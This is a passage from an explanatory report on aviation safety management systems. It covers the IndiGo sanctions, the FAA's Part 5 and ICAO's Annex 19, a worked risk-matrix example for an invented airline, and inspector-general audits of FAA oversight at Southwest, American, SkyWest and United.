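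The fine was small for a company of IndiGo's size. The Hindustan Times put the total at 0.31 per cent of the airline's annual profit, and Mark Martin, an aviation consultant, told the newspaper that it roughly equalled the cost of employing 20 pilots. IndiGo's pilot workforce had shrunk by almost 380 in nine months, so if Martin's estimate is right, the airline could have saved far more on pilots than it paid in fines. The disruption probably cost IndiGo much more in other ways. Mint reported that its profit for the quarter fell by 78 per cent from a year earlier, although some of the fall may have had other causes.

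IndiGo had a new chief executive, Willie Walsh, by 1 December 2026, according to Outlook India (2026). The DGCA's orders had not required Elbers to leave, so his departure does not count as a regulatory sanction.

IndiGo also shows the difficulty with naming a chief operating officer as accountable executive. Under the American tests, he would qualify only if he controlled the hiring of pilots and the money to pay them. The filing does not set out how the airline divided those powers between him and the chief executive. If the chief executive held them, the airline had named the wrong person by American standards, and the DGCA's decision to caution the chief executive as well would have been a sensible correction.

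### Does naming one person help?

In a large company, each manager can have a plausible excuse for a safety failure. The safety director warned people but had no budget, the finance director did not hear the warning, and the head of operations followed a schedule others had approved. A rule like section 5.25 makes it harder for all these excuses to hold at once. Safety managers must report to someone who can fund a solution, and inspectors know whom to question if nothing changes.

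IndiGo had an accountable manager throughout the decline in its pilot numbers, so the title alone did not ensure that the airline prepared for the new rules. This one case cannot show how often accountable managers at other airlines have avoided a crisis by hiring more crews, which rarely makes the news.

Companies could use the accountable executive as a scapegoat. An owner could give the title to a manager with little power, underfund the airline and dismiss the manager after an accident. The money and staff tests are the main protection against this, but they work only if inspectors compare the letter of designation with how the company makes decisions. The FAA has no separate approval step, which makes that check easier to miss.

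Once a regulator has punished someone, it may also stop looking into the schedules and budgets that made the failure likely. The DGCA avoided the worst of this at IndiGo. It tied a bank guarantee to reforms in leadership, staffing, digital systems and board oversight, according to Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions*. It also opened an internal inquiry on the ministry's instructions, according to The Wire's *DGCA Fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 Crore After December Flight Chaos* (2026). Including the board was useful because directors can put pressure on an accountable manager without holding the title.

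The effect on reporting is harder to judge. A pilot who admits a mistake worries about her own job, and according to ICAO's annex, trust that honest errors will go unpunished is fundamental to safety reporting. Part 5 requires a confidential system in which employees can report without fear of reprisal, and ICAO requires a company's safety policy to state when disciplinary action will not apply. Sanctions on the executive need not weaken these protections, because if a pilot reports fatigue and the regulator warns her boss for ignoring the report, the warning does not expose her to punishment.

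Middle managers are in a more awkward position, because they may be punished for the problems they report to their superiors. After the IndiGo case, the head of another airline's control centre might warn his superiors earlier and in writing, so that he could prove it later. Or he might keep his doubts out of the record, in case they were used to show that he had known about the problem. His choice would probably depend on what he expected the regulator to punish. He would have a good reason to speak up if the regulator sanctioned managers for ignoring or hiding warnings and gave them credit for raising problems they could not solve themselves.

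## What does a safety management system require a company to do?

A manager who keeps doubts off the record for fear of punishment withholds information a safety management system is meant to collect. Part 5 of the FAA's rules sets out in some detail how a company must gather warnings, judge how serious they are, change something in response and check whether the change worked. It leaves each company to decide how much risk is too much.

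### How the four components fit together

Part 5 divides the system into four components. Under **safety policy**, the company sets its objectives and assigns accountability in a document that the accountable executive signs. **Safety risk management** means finding hazards, judging their risk and choosing controls. **Safety assurance** is the monitoring that follows, through audits, investigations and staff reports. **Safety promotion** covers training and telling employees about hazards and the reasons for new procedures.

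The components form a loop because the company has to act on what its monitoring finds. If an audit reveals a new hazard or a control that is not working, the company must go back to risk management. An airline that wrote thorough risk assessments but never followed them up would be breaking the rule.

In Part 5, a hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Risk combines the severity and likelihood of a hazard's effect. In 2023 the FAA proposed adopting ICAO's wider definition of a hazard, which covers anything with the "potential" to cause an accident, but it dropped the idea after companies objected that the definition had no clear limit. It did add incidents, which are events short of an accident, to its own definition because the same conditions tend to produce both. For example, whatever brings two aircraft too close together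 could also make them collide.

The system only has to cover aviation safety. Phoenix Air Group, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that a puddle of oil on a hangar floor is a hazard under its own system but not under the FAA's definition. The FAA kept that definition so that the rule would not extend to general workplace safety, though a company's system may cover more.

### What starts a risk assessment

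A company must apply risk management when it:

- introduces a new system;
- changes an existing system;
- develops an operating procedure; or
- finds a new hazard, or a control that does not work, through its monitoring.

The list includes planned changes so that companies look for hazards before an accident happens. If Larkfield Air, the invented airline from the earlier sections, moved its crew rosters to new software, it would have to ask what could go wrong. Under the American rule, IndiGo's switch to new limits on pilots' hours would probably have counted as a change to an existing system.

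The company must first analyse the system concerned, including its purpose, operating environment, procedures, connections with other systems, and the people and equipment it needs. It uses this analysis to identify hazards, then assesses the risk of each and develops any controls the assessment shows are needed. Before putting a control into use, it must judge whether the risk would be acceptable with the control in place.

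A small company can do all this with a notebook. The FAA gave the example of an air tour firm with two helicopters and four pilots. One pilot reports a new power line across a canyon on the tour route, with no markers to make it visible. The firm telephones the power company and learns that the line is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. It rates the severity of a collision as catastrophic and the likelihood as high, decides the risk is unacceptable, and moves the route. It then tells the pilots why and checks that they are flying the new path.

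Part 5 sets how long a company must keep each type of record. It must keep the results of its risk management for as long as the risk control remains relevant, and the results of its monitoring for at least five years. It must keep training records for as long as the employee works there, and safety communications, including hazard notices to other organisations, for at least two years. Canada's regulator warned the FAA that two years might be too short to reveal trends. The FAA replied that the two-year minimum applied only to the messages, and that companies would keep the record of the hazard for as long as the control remained relevant.

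### One hazard from first report to repair

The FAA also gave an example of the loop in a larger company. An airline's pilots notice that landings at one airport have become more difficult and report this to their managers. The managers see several similar reports, begin a risk assessment and notify the airport. The FAA argued that without a safety management system, the pilots might never have passed on their observations and nobody would have found the problem.

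The FAA did not give a cause or any figures. In the version below, the airline is called Larkfield, and the airport, the cause and all the numbers are invented.

Larkfield makes 300 landings a month at Port Ellery. In one month, six of its pilots report through the airline's confidential reporting system that they are touching down later than they intended. Employees can also use the system to propose solutions. The protection against reprisal covers only the act of reporting, so the airline could still discipline a pilot for landing badly through recklessness, under its policy on unacceptable behaviour.

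Larkfield's safety staff check the reports against recorded flight data. Over the previous year, 3 landings in 3,600 touched down beyond the proper zone, or 1 in 1,200. In the past month, 6 in 300 did, or 1 in 50. The staff then find that the lights beside the runway, which show pilots whether they are too high or too low, have slipped out of line and are guiding aircraft in too high.

The misaligned lights are the hazard, and Larkfield is worried that they could lead to a jet running off the end of the runway. It needs to estimate the likelihood of such an overrun, which is far lower than that of a late touchdown. Larkfield assumes that the runway is wet for 1 landing in 10, that late touchdowns are no more common in the rain, and that 1 in 20 late touchdowns on a wet runway would end in an overrun. Multiplying these by the 1-in-50 rate of late touchdowns gives one overrun in 10,000 landings,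 or about one every three years at the current schedule.

Larkfield uses a risk matrix to judge whether this is acceptable. The matrix is a grid that combines a score for likelihood with one for severity. Neither Part 5 nor Annex 19 requires a matrix, and the helicopter firm in the FAA's example rated its risk in words. Larkfield chose to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two.

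| Score | Likelihood of the effect | Severity of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than once a year | Many deaths |
| 4 | Once in 1 to 5 years | Serious injuries or a wrecked aircraft |
| 3 | Once in 5 to 25 years | Minor injuries or a damaged aircraft |
| 2 | Once in 25 to 100 years | Emergency procedures, but nobody hurt |
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Delay or inconvenience |

Larkfield's safety policy allows a duty manager to accept a risk that scores up to 5, the director of operations up to 10 and the accountable executive up to 15. Nobody may accept a higher score. An overrun rates 4 for severity and, at one every three years, 4 for likelihood. Multiplying the two gives a score of 16, so Larkfield must reduce the risk or stop landing at Port Ellery.

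Larkfield tells its pilots to ignore the lights, follow the electronic glide path on their instruments, and abandon any landing that is running long. It expects this to cut late touchdowns to 1 in 600, which would bring the score down to 8. The director of operations accepts that risk. Larkfield also notifies the airport, since only the airport can realign the lights, and messages every pilot to explain the new procedure and the reason for it.

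Two months later, the safety staff look at the data again. They had predicted about one late touchdown in 600 landings with the control in place, but there were four. If the control were working as predicted, a result that bad would come up by chance only about one time in fifty. The staff find that some pilots still follow the lights out of habit, especially at night. The score is now 12, higher than the director of operations may accept, so the decision passes to the accountable executive.

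The executive considers the result when she reviews the airline's safety performance. She could lawfully accept a 12 under the airline's policy, but she bars landings on that runway in wet conditions until the airport repairs the lights. The restriction delays or diverts roughly one flight a day.

| Stage | Late touchdowns | Estimated overruns | Score | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lights slipped | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 67 years | 2 × 4 = 8 | Director of operations |
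| Lights misaligned, no control | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3 years | 4 × 4 = 16 | Nobody |
| New procedure, as predicted | 1 in 600 | 1 in 33 years | 2 × 4 = 8 | Director of operations |
| New procedure, as measured | 1 in 150 | 1 in 8 years | 3 × 4 = 12 | Accountable executive |
| No landings on the wet runway | 1 in 150 | Less than 1 in 100 years | 1 × 4 = 4 | Duty manager |
| Lights repaired, ban lifted | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 67 years | 2 × 4 = 8 | Director of operations |

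The score rises from 4 to 8 when Larkfield lifts the ban. The airline could have kept the lower risk by never landing there in the rain again, but its policy requires only that the risk be acceptable. The second edition of ICAO's Annex 19 similarly defines safety as a state in which risks "are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

### Telling other organisations about a hazard

Larkfield had a legal duty to notify the airport. Since 2024, a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment must tell any "interfacing person" who, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard. Interfacing persons are organisations that contribute to the safety of the company's products or services, such as airports, repair stations, aircraft manufacturers and parts suppliers. Passengers and competitors do not normally count.

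A company with a safety management system that receives such a notice must investigate it. The FAA added this duty in the final rule. Its 2023 proposal would only have required companies to have a way of receiving notices.

The FAA explained the duty with the example of an air ambulance helicopter that nearly flew into the ground. The operator finds that the terrain alarm's spoken warnings are sometimes too quiet to hear. It sees no damage or wear, so it suspects a fault in the design or production and calls the helicopter's manufacturer. It learns that a previous owner had the alarm installed years after the helicopter was built, so the operator traces the alarm's maker and sends it a description of the fault, leaving out the crew's names and any confidential business information.

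The operator has no duty under this rule to warn other helicopter operators that use the same alarm, because they do not contribute to its own safety. Those operators depend on the maker to act. But a firm that makes only alarms might have no duty under Part 5 to investigate the notice, because Part 5 does not cover companies whose only design approval is for a modification to someone else's aircraft. Older rules on reporting defects and accidents still apply, and the FAA could learn of the fault through those.

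GE Aerospace objected to the notification duty because the company that finds a hazard may not know who is best placed to deal with it, so the FAA limited the duty to what the company itself knows. The Cargo Airline Association feared that staff would become less willing to report. In the FAA's example, the operator removes the names before sending the notice, which partly addresses this concern, but crew members at a small firm might still be easy to identify.

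Several companies worried about trade secrets. The FAA conceded that it could not stop a private company from passing on a notice, and suggested non-disclosure agreements. It also expected that if a company could not describe a hazard without revealing secrets, that company would usually be best placed to fix it.

A federal statute shields safety information from public disclosure requests when a company submits it to the FAA voluntarily. If the FAA is the organisation that could address a hazard, the notice is compulsory and therefore unprotected, although the agency would still remove trade secrets before releasing it. If a company notified an airport and then sent the FAA a copy, the copy would be protected because the company had no duty to send it.

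### How the requirement developed

In 2007 the FAA began testing these systems with volunteers, mainly large airlines. In July 2009 it asked the public whether it should require a wide range of companies to have them, including manufacturers, repair stations and flight schools. Congress then passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which directed the FAA to require a system at every Part 121 airline. To meet the statute's deadline, the FAA left the other companies out of the rule.

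The FAA issued the resulting rule, which created Part 5, in January 2015. By 2018, it had accepted a safety management system from every Part 121 airline. Part 135 air taxis and charter firms did not need one until the 2024 rule, which also covered air tour operators and many manufacturers. The FAA started with airlines in large part because of the 2010 statute, so the order does not show that it thought smaller operators could do without such a system.

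ICAO's Council adopted Annex 19 in February 2013, bringing together safety management provisions previously scattered across six other annexes. The second edition, adopted in March 2016, began to apply in November 2019. According to ICAO, it extended the duty to companies that design or build engines and propellers, and turned earlier guidance on protecting safety reports into formal standards and recommendations. Annex 19's framework for companies has the same four components as Part 5, divided into 12 elements.

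Amendment 2, which applies from 26 November 2026, again extends the requirement to more companies. ICAO's letter to its member states lists three additions: operators certified to fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally, the approved maintenance firms that serve them, and certified heliports. States may also require a system in any other part of aviation, such as ground handling (servicing aircraft at airports). For companies already covered, the amendment puts more emphasis on risks that arise where one organisation's work meets another's, as with the lights at Port Ellery.

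ICAO expects companies to need one to two years to update their procedures and two to five years to implement the new provisions on measuring safety performance. The amendment applies from November 2026, only 17 months after ICAO's Council adopted it, so on these estimates some companies will still be working on the performance measures long after that date. ICAO asked states to report by 26 October 2026 any differences that will remain between their rules and the annex.

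### The state's own safety programme

Annex 19 also requires each state to run a state safety programme with the same four components, applied to its whole aviation system. The programme is based on eight basic elements of safety oversight: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, technical guidance for them, licensing, surveillance, and a process for fixing problems. A state may delegate parts of this work to another state or a regional body, but it remains responsible for them.

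Companies keep their own responsibilities under the programme. A state must require airlines, air traffic services, certified airports, aircraft designers and manufacturers, and certain maintenance and training firms to run safety management systems. The state must also collect safety data itself, through a mandatory incident reporting system and a voluntary system to collect information that the mandatory one misses.

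According to ICAO, national analysis of this data is meant to find hazards that individual companies might miss. Suppose Larkfield made only a tenth of the landings at Port Ellery and nine other airlines made the rest. Each airline might have had at most one late touchdown that month and dismissed it as a pilot's mistake. An authority with all ten airlines' reports would be much more likely to connect them. It could also warn every operator about a faulty helicopter alarm, including those the air ambulance company had no duty to tell. The annex requires the state to pass the information on to other countries if the matter might interest them.

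Under Amendment 2, states should use their programmes to manage the risks of their own changes, such as a reorganisation of the authority, much as companies must. ICAO also wants states to develop "safety intelligence", the use of analysed safety data to guide decisions, and to share it more widely. The FAA already uses safety management systems in many of its own departments.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

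Section 5.55(b) of Part 5 requires a company to define a process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum risk, so Larkfield chose its own scales and limit of 15. Another airline at Port Ellery might use the same scales but let its accountable executive accept a score of 16. It could then keep landing in the rain with misaligned lights and no risk control, at an estimated one overrun every three years. The FAA might intervene under its other powers, but the airline would have followed its own procedure.

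The main argument for leaving the choice to companies is that they know their own operations best. The FAA argued that they are best placed to prevent accidents because they are "closest to the hazards." A limit that made sense for an airline with thousands of flights a day might mean little for a firm with two helicopters. Regulators also cannot set limits for hazards that nobody has found yet. For the same reason, the FAA's cost estimate for the 2024 rule, $47.4 million a year, covers developing and running the systems but not the risk controls, since the hazards they would address were still unknown.

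A company must still follow the rest of aviation law when it decides which risks to accept. Larkfield could not decide that unqualified captains were an acceptable risk, whatever its risk matrix showed. ICAO describes compliance with safety regulations as the foundation of a safety management system, and the company uses its own judgement to decide what to do beyond that minimum.

The main objection to letting a company set its own risk limit is a conflict of interest. The company pays for the controls, while passengers and crew bear most of the risk and have no say in the limit. Some comments on the 2024 rule show how companies may weigh cost against risk. The National Business Aviation Association objected to a code of ethics that made safety the highest priority. It told the FAA that an organisation's highest priority was to sustain the business through maximising profit, balanced against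 appropriate risk control. The FAA kept the wording, but a company can sign such a code and still set a limit that allows too much risk.

A company can also reach the answer it wants by adjusting its estimates. Larkfield assumed that 1 in 20 late touchdowns on a wet runway would end in an overrun. If it had assumed 1 in 60, the first score would have been 12 instead of 16, and the accountable executive could have accepted the risk without any risk control. Larkfield has never had such an overrun, so both figures are guesses, and an inspector would struggle to prove either wrong.

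The matrix also has faults. On Larkfield's scales, a crash that kills everyone on board and is expected less than once in 100 years scores 5, the same as a delay that happens more than once a year, and a duty manager may accept either. Scoring hazards one at a time also hides the total risk. If Larkfield had 40 separate hazards, each likely to cause a serious accident once in 67 years, it should expect one of those accidents about every 20 months, although each hazard would score only 8. Part 5 does not require the company to add up the risks.

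A regulator might not set the limits any better. The second edition of Annex 19 required each state to establish an acceptable level of safety performance for its aviation system. States found this hard to do, so ICAO replaced the requirement in Amendment 2 with more basic provisions on measuring and managing performance. This suggests that a single official figure for acceptable risk would be difficult to agree on, though regulators might still be able to set narrower limits, such as one for a single runway.

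The argument from knowledge is strongest for finding hazards and designing controls, where pilots and engineers see things that an inspector would miss. It is weaker for setting the limit on acceptable risk, because an airline can know a runway well without knowing how much risk its passengers would accept. The FAA could let companies choose their own scales but require that only the accountable executive accept a risk of multiple deaths, however unlikely, and that companies explain any change to their limits. Under the first requirement, Larkfield's duty manager could no longer accept the risk of a fatal crash as readily as the risk of a late departure.

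## How does the regulator check an airline's safety management system?

Part 5 lets a company set its own risk limits, so passengers depend on the regulator to notice if a company sets them too high or underestimates its risks. Government auditors have repeatedly found that the FAA's inspections of safety management systems (SMS) missed weak risk assessments.

### Checks at entry

As a new airline, Larkfield Air had to demonstrate its safety management system to inspectors before it could carry passengers. Operators that were already flying when the FAA extended Part 5 in 2024 face lighter checks.

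| Operator | What the FAA requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Part 121 airline already flying | A system acceptable to the FAA | March 2018 |
| The same airline, after the 2024 changes | An updated system, which the FAA does not have to accept | 28 May 2025 |
| Part 135 operator or air tour firm already flying | A declaration that its system complies | 28 May 2027 |
| New Part 121 or Part 135 applicant | A system that inspectors assess during certification | Before the certificate |

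The FAA proposed that the large airlines submit their 2024 revisions for acceptance, but dropped this requirement from the final rule. It also gave existing charter and commuter operators three years to comply instead of the proposed two. The FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024) calls the document these operators must submit a "declaration of compliance".

A charter firm can declare that it complies with Part 5 and keep flying without the FAA first agreeing that it does. Part 5 requires every operator to give the FAA information showing that its system meets the rule, but only if the FAA asks for it.

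Acceptance was not always a thorough check either. DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), an audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reports that senior FAA managers said the agency had rushed the process and the training to meet its deadlines. The inspectors responsible for Southwest were not ready to oversee its system when the FAA accepted it.

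### Routine inspections

The FAA assigns an office, called a certificate management office, to each large U.S. airline. According to DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls* (2021), an audit of the office that oversees American Airlines, about 60 inspectors supervised nearly 900 aircraft and 9,000 mechanics and aircraft inspectors, and could check only a small part of the airline's work.

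Inspectors plan their work with the Safety Assurance System, which is meant to direct their attention to the greatest risks. They record the risks they see at the airline and work through standard lists of questions. The local office evaluates the airline's SMS every year. Every five years, or sooner if the airline's risk factors increase, a team from outside the office examines the whole airline.

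The FAA's *Safety Integration Division* page describes the intended approach as "systems-based" and "risk-focused", rather than checking tasks one by one. If Larkfield doubled its fleet in a year, an inspector following this approach would ask whether each new aircraft had the required papers, and also how the airline had assessed the effects of the growth on training and maintenance.

### How European authorities grade a system

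European authorities can use EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), which distinguishes having a procedure from getting results with it. Inspectors give each feature of a company's system one of four grades. The last column below is based on an EASA form for aircraft design organisations that applies these grades to the safety policy.

| Grade | General meaning | Example: the safety policy |
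|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented the feature | The accountable manager has signed a policy that covers legal requirements, best practice and continuous improvement |
| Suitable | The feature fits the company's size, complexity and risks | The policy is easy to read and specific to the company |
| Operating | The company uses the feature and it produces an output | The company reviews the policy periodically |
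| Effective | The feature achieves its aim and improves safety | The accountable manager understands the policy and is fully engaged in carrying it out |

The tool describes what an inspector should expect to see for three of the grades. It has no description for "suitable" because EASA considered it impossible to write one for every type and size of organisation. Instead, the company must explain why its arrangements suit it, and the authority assesses the explanation.

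Regulators from several countries use the same grades in SM ICG's *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019). EASA issued a second edition of its own tool in September 2023 (Masson, *EASA publishes Management System Assessment Tool Edition 2.0*, 2023). Companies can also use EASA's tool to assess themselves or their subcontractors.

The grades let an inspector record that a company has a good manual but has not yet put it into practice. The top grade is harder to award reliably because, in the example, it depends on judging one person's understanding and commitment. An accountable manager could explain the policy very well in an interview and still refuse to pay for more pilots.

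### Corrections, penalties and voluntary disclosure

Suppose an inspector finds that a Larkfield mechanic skipped a step in an engine check. Before October 2015, the inspector would probably have sent a formal letter of correction. The FAA then adopted what it now calls the Compliance Program, under which the usual response is a "compliance action". Larkfield would have to find out why the mechanic skipped the step and agree with the FAA on a plan to prevent it from happening again, but would face no penalty.

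This option is available only if the violation was neither intentional nor reckless and the airline is willing and able to correct it. Otherwise, the inspector must take enforcement action, which can mean a fine or the suspension or revocation of the certificate.

The change had a large effect at American Airlines. The FAA took 572 enforcement actions against the airline between 2010 and 2015, then 310 enforcement actions and 516 compliance actions in the following five years. These figures do not show whether American's maintenance improved, because the FAA had changed how it responded to violations.

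An airline can also report its own violations through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA does not penalise a disclosed violation if the airline meets certain conditions, including ending the violation immediately. The airline must also find the cause and propose a lasting fix, and inspectors must confirm that the fix works before they close the case.

Regulators give up the chance to punish because they need information that only the airline has. If Larkfield expected a fine for every fault it reported, it would have a reason to stop looking for them or to keep them out of its records. ICAO's limits on using safety reports in disciplinary or legal proceedings serve the same purpose for individual employees.

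The condition that the violation must end is essential, because an airline could otherwise break the same rule every week and avoid a penalty by reporting it each time. Southwest did something close to this.

### The 2020 audit of Southwest's oversight

In early 2018, the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office received a complaint about the FAA's supervision of Southwest, one of the largest American airlines. That April, an engine failed on Southwest Flight 1380 and debris broke into the cabin. A passenger died, the first to die in an accident on a U.S. airline in more than nine years. The office began its audit in July 2018 and published it in February 2020.

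The auditors described two cases in which the FAA let Southwest keep breaking a rule because the airline had rated the risk as low. The first concerned the weight of its aircraft. Pilots need to know how heavy an aircraft is and how the load is distributed, because errors can make take-off and landing dangerous. Southwest's workers counted bags by hand, gate agents typed in the results, and both groups made mistakes.

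The FAA opened an investigation after Southwest's pilots filed more safety reports. Southwest agreed with the FAA to audit a quarter of its daily flights, investigate any weight discrepancy over 300 pounds, and report those over 1,500 pounds as voluntary disclosures. The 1,500-pound threshold came from Southwest's own analysis, from which it concluded that smaller errors did not affect safety. FAA rules require accurate weights but do not define "accurate".

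Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest recorded more than 4,000 weight discrepancies of at least 300 pounds. Each month, between 7 and 24 exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000. The numbers were falling, but the violations continued, so the airline should not have been able to keep using the disclosure programme.

The FAA's principal inspector accepted the reports because Southwest had rated the risk as low and because accepting them reduced the office's administrative work. The office closed the investigation without a penalty, although the inspector did not think Southwest had found the real cause.

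The FAA replied that inspectors from its Alaska Airlines office had reviewed the approach in July 2018 and found it appropriate. It added that miscounted bags had rarely affected an aircraft's loading significantly. Southwest's low rating may therefore have been reasonable, but it did not excuse the airline from the rule. The FAA can grant an exemption if it finds that this would be in the public interest and equally safe. The auditors told the FAA to either grant one or make Southwest comply.

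The second case concerned 88 used aircraft that Southwest had bought, mostly from foreign airlines. Representatives hired by Southwest and authorised by the FAA had approved 71 of them on the same day a repair station inspected them, although the process normally takes three to four weeks. The representatives had relied on the airline's summaries instead of reviewing the full records.

FAA inspectors began finding discrepancies in December 2017. Southwest later discovered 360 major repairs it had not known about, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying under a plan that gave the airline until July 2020 to inspect them all. By October 2019, Southwest had inspected 39 aircraft and found undocumented, non-conforming or unverifiable repairs on 24. Those 24 had made more than 150,000 flights, carrying up to 17.2 million passengers.

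The auditors briefed the FAA that month, and the agency's audit director asked for immediate action, possibly including suspension of the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. The FAA first asked Southwest for further risk assessments. It later said it would ground any aircraft that had not completed the inspections and repairs by 31 January 2020.

### What inspectors missed in Southwest's risk assessments

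The FAA had relied on Southwest's risk assessments in both cases, but its inspectors did not routinely evaluate them. The agency had given inspectors no guidance on how to do so.

Southwest changed its pilot training to meet new requirements on recovering from stalls and bounced landings. An FAA manager called this the biggest change to pilot training in decades. Inspectors approved Southwest's programme without asking for its risk assessment. The airline had not done one, although Part 5 required it.

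In February 2019, a Southwest aircraft carrying 146 passengers hit the runway with both wings while trying to land in strong gusts in Connecticut. The FAA investigated and recommended that Southwest consider including gusts in all its wind limits. The agency did not know that Southwest had concluded in a risk assessment that the gusts and the other factors involved were not hazards. It would have learned more about Southwest's system from that conclusion than it did from the existence of an assessment.

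The auditors also interviewed 46 FAA staff who oversaw Southwest, and 28 raised concerns about the airline's safety culture, meaning how much its people prioritize safety over other goals. FAA managers still approved Southwest's flights to Hawaii, saying they could not consider culture because the airline met the technical requirements.

These interviews are weaker evidence than the repair records because relations between the office and the airline were poor. Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020) reports that Southwest "adamantly" rejected the criticism of its culture as unsubstantiated. The airline also said it had fixed the weight and data problems and done extensive maintenance on 80 of the 88 aircraft.

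FAA whistleblowers made similar allegations, according to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles such disclosures. In a follow-up investigation, the FAA could not establish that Southwest had pressed mechanics to sign off unfinished work, because the allegations were too general to investigate.

### What the auditors recommended and what the FAA did

The inspector general made 11 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The most important for safety management were to:

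- stop airlines and inspectors from using an SMS as a substitute for complying with regulations;
- tell inspectors how to evaluate an airline's risk assessments, including whether it has found the root cause and chosen suitable corrections; and
- tell inspectors how to assess safety culture and take it into account in their decisions.

The FAA set a target of September 2020 for the first and third, and September 2021 for the guidance on risk assessments. In April 2018 it had already withdrawn the airline's authority to do its own conformity inspections on aircraft joining its fleet, and in June 2019 it had replaced the leadership of the FAA's Southwest office.

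Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported in February that the FAA had still not carried out all the recommendations made by several audits since 2019 on reviewing airlines' safety management systems and data.

### Later audits of American, SkyWest and United

The 2021 DOT OIG audit looked at the FAA's work with American Airlines, which had gone almost two decades without a fatal accident. It examined a sample of 60 closed compliance actions involving 185 violations. DOT OIG found that in 171 of the violations, FAA inspectors had accepted an explanation that did not identify the true root cause. In 121 of these, the airline had blamed human error. One explanation was a supervisor's "complacency."

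That figure may be a little harsh, because the FAA guidance that rules out human error as a root cause dates from October 2020, after all the cases in the sample. The auditors said, however, that the guidance matched existing industry practice. The concern is still sound. If Larkfield blames a careless mechanic for a mistake caused by confusing instructions, it will retrain him, and the next mechanic may make the same mistake.

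American's risk ratings also looked too low in some cases. A mechanic recorded tyre-pressure checks without using a gauge. The airline rated the risk as very low and listed the consequence as failing to track its gauges properly, without mentioning that an aircraft might fly with the wrong tyre pressure.

In another case, an aircraft flew for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. American rated the risk as moderate, which meant a director could approve the plan to deal with it. If American had put the problem in its "airworthiness" category, the rating could have risen to serious, which would have required a vice president's approval.

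The auditors also compared three FAA inspections of American's SMS. In January 2020, one inspector found a problem on 1 of 21 questions. Later that year, FAA headquarters told its offices to review every major airline's system using six broad questions, and the FAA's principal inspector for American found no problems. Between October 2020 and March 2021, six inspectors used the original 21 questions and found problems on 19.

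The standard questions were mainly about whether managers had enough authority and suitable processes, so the team added evidence of particular failures to its answers. The FAA attributed the difference in results to both the larger team and this more thorough method, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Either way, the first inspection's result was weak evidence about American's system.

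The inspector general recommended regular team inspections. The FAA offered to strengthen its five-yearly evaluations instead, which the auditors considered too infrequent.

More recent audits found that inspectors struggled to obtain airlines' data. At SkyWest, a large regional airline, delays in getting safety data made it harder for the FAA to resolve violations, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*. The FAA rejected a recommendation for uniform procedures, saying its offices worked with airlines in different ways. The inspector general warned that inspectors who do not analyse past data miss repeated violations and their causes (AIN, 2026).

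Inspectors had similar trouble at United Airlines. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* reported that United showed them parts of its SMS records in virtual meetings but did not allow screenshots. Inspectors could view the records under supervision at a United site but could not take them away.

Airlines were reluctant to share such records because the law does not protect all of them from public disclosure requests. Some inspectors did not know that airlines can mark the data as confidential, or that inspectors have the right to request it under certain conditions. Inspectors may therefore get less safety data when it is unclear how well the law protects it.

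### Can an inspector tell whether the system changes decisions?

An inspector visiting Larkfield could quickly confirm that it had a risk matrix, a reporting system and a signed safety policy. She would find it much harder to tell whether the airline made safer decisions because of them, since she cannot see what it would have done without them.

The best evidence that the system works would be a decision that cost the airline money. Larkfield's accountable executive barred wet landings at Port Ellery after the airline's data showed that the first risk control had not worked. An inspector could trace that decision from the pilots' reports through the measurements to the diverted flights. If every assessment in the file approved what managers already wanted to do, she would have reason to look further.

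The inspector has to judge whether the assessment is right, as well as whether it changed a decision. Southwest's weight analysis, for example, helped persuade the FAA to let the violations continue.

She could rate a sample of hazards herself before looking at the airline's scores, and then ask managers to explain the differences. She could also compare the airline's predictions with later results, as Larkfield's own staff did at Port Ellery. Both checks would test the airline's judgement, which a checklist of procedures does not. Neither would prove that the system was effective, since experts can disagree about a rating and accidents are too rare to provide many results to compare.

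This kind of inspection could go too far. FAA managers told the Southwest auditors that finding the root cause was the airline's job and that inspectors should stay out of it. FAA guidance said otherwise, but the managers had a point about responsibility, because airlines might learn to wait for the FAA's answer if inspectors rewrote every assessment. Questioning a sample of assessments would avoid most of this problem.

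### The staff and skills needed

Inspectors need training to check a safety management system. The auditors interviewed 18 maintenance inspectors about American Airlines, and 5 had received no training in root cause analysis. Six of the other 13 said their courses lacked the detail they needed to judge whether a correction would work. An inspector who is very good at spotting faulty repairs may have no experience of questioning a probability estimate.

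The FAA promised to begin new training by the end of 2022. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* page also treats judging effectiveness as a core capability that authorities must have.

In *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, said that the FAA's safety staff need technical expertise across the full range of aviation technologies. These staff must also be able to oversee safety management over a product's whole life and in all the organisations involved. The National Academies also said that a regulator cannot ensure safety by examining only the main company's processes, or by overseeing each contractor separately.

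The FAA does not have enough inspectors even for its existing checks. A third of the posts in the office that oversees United were vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. The office failed to complete 8 of 22 required inspections of United's main maintenance contractors in the 2023 financial year, and 13 of 22 in 2024. Yamat (2026) reported in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* that managers had told inspectors to do some inspections virtually when staff or travel money ran short, although FAA policy was to postpone them.

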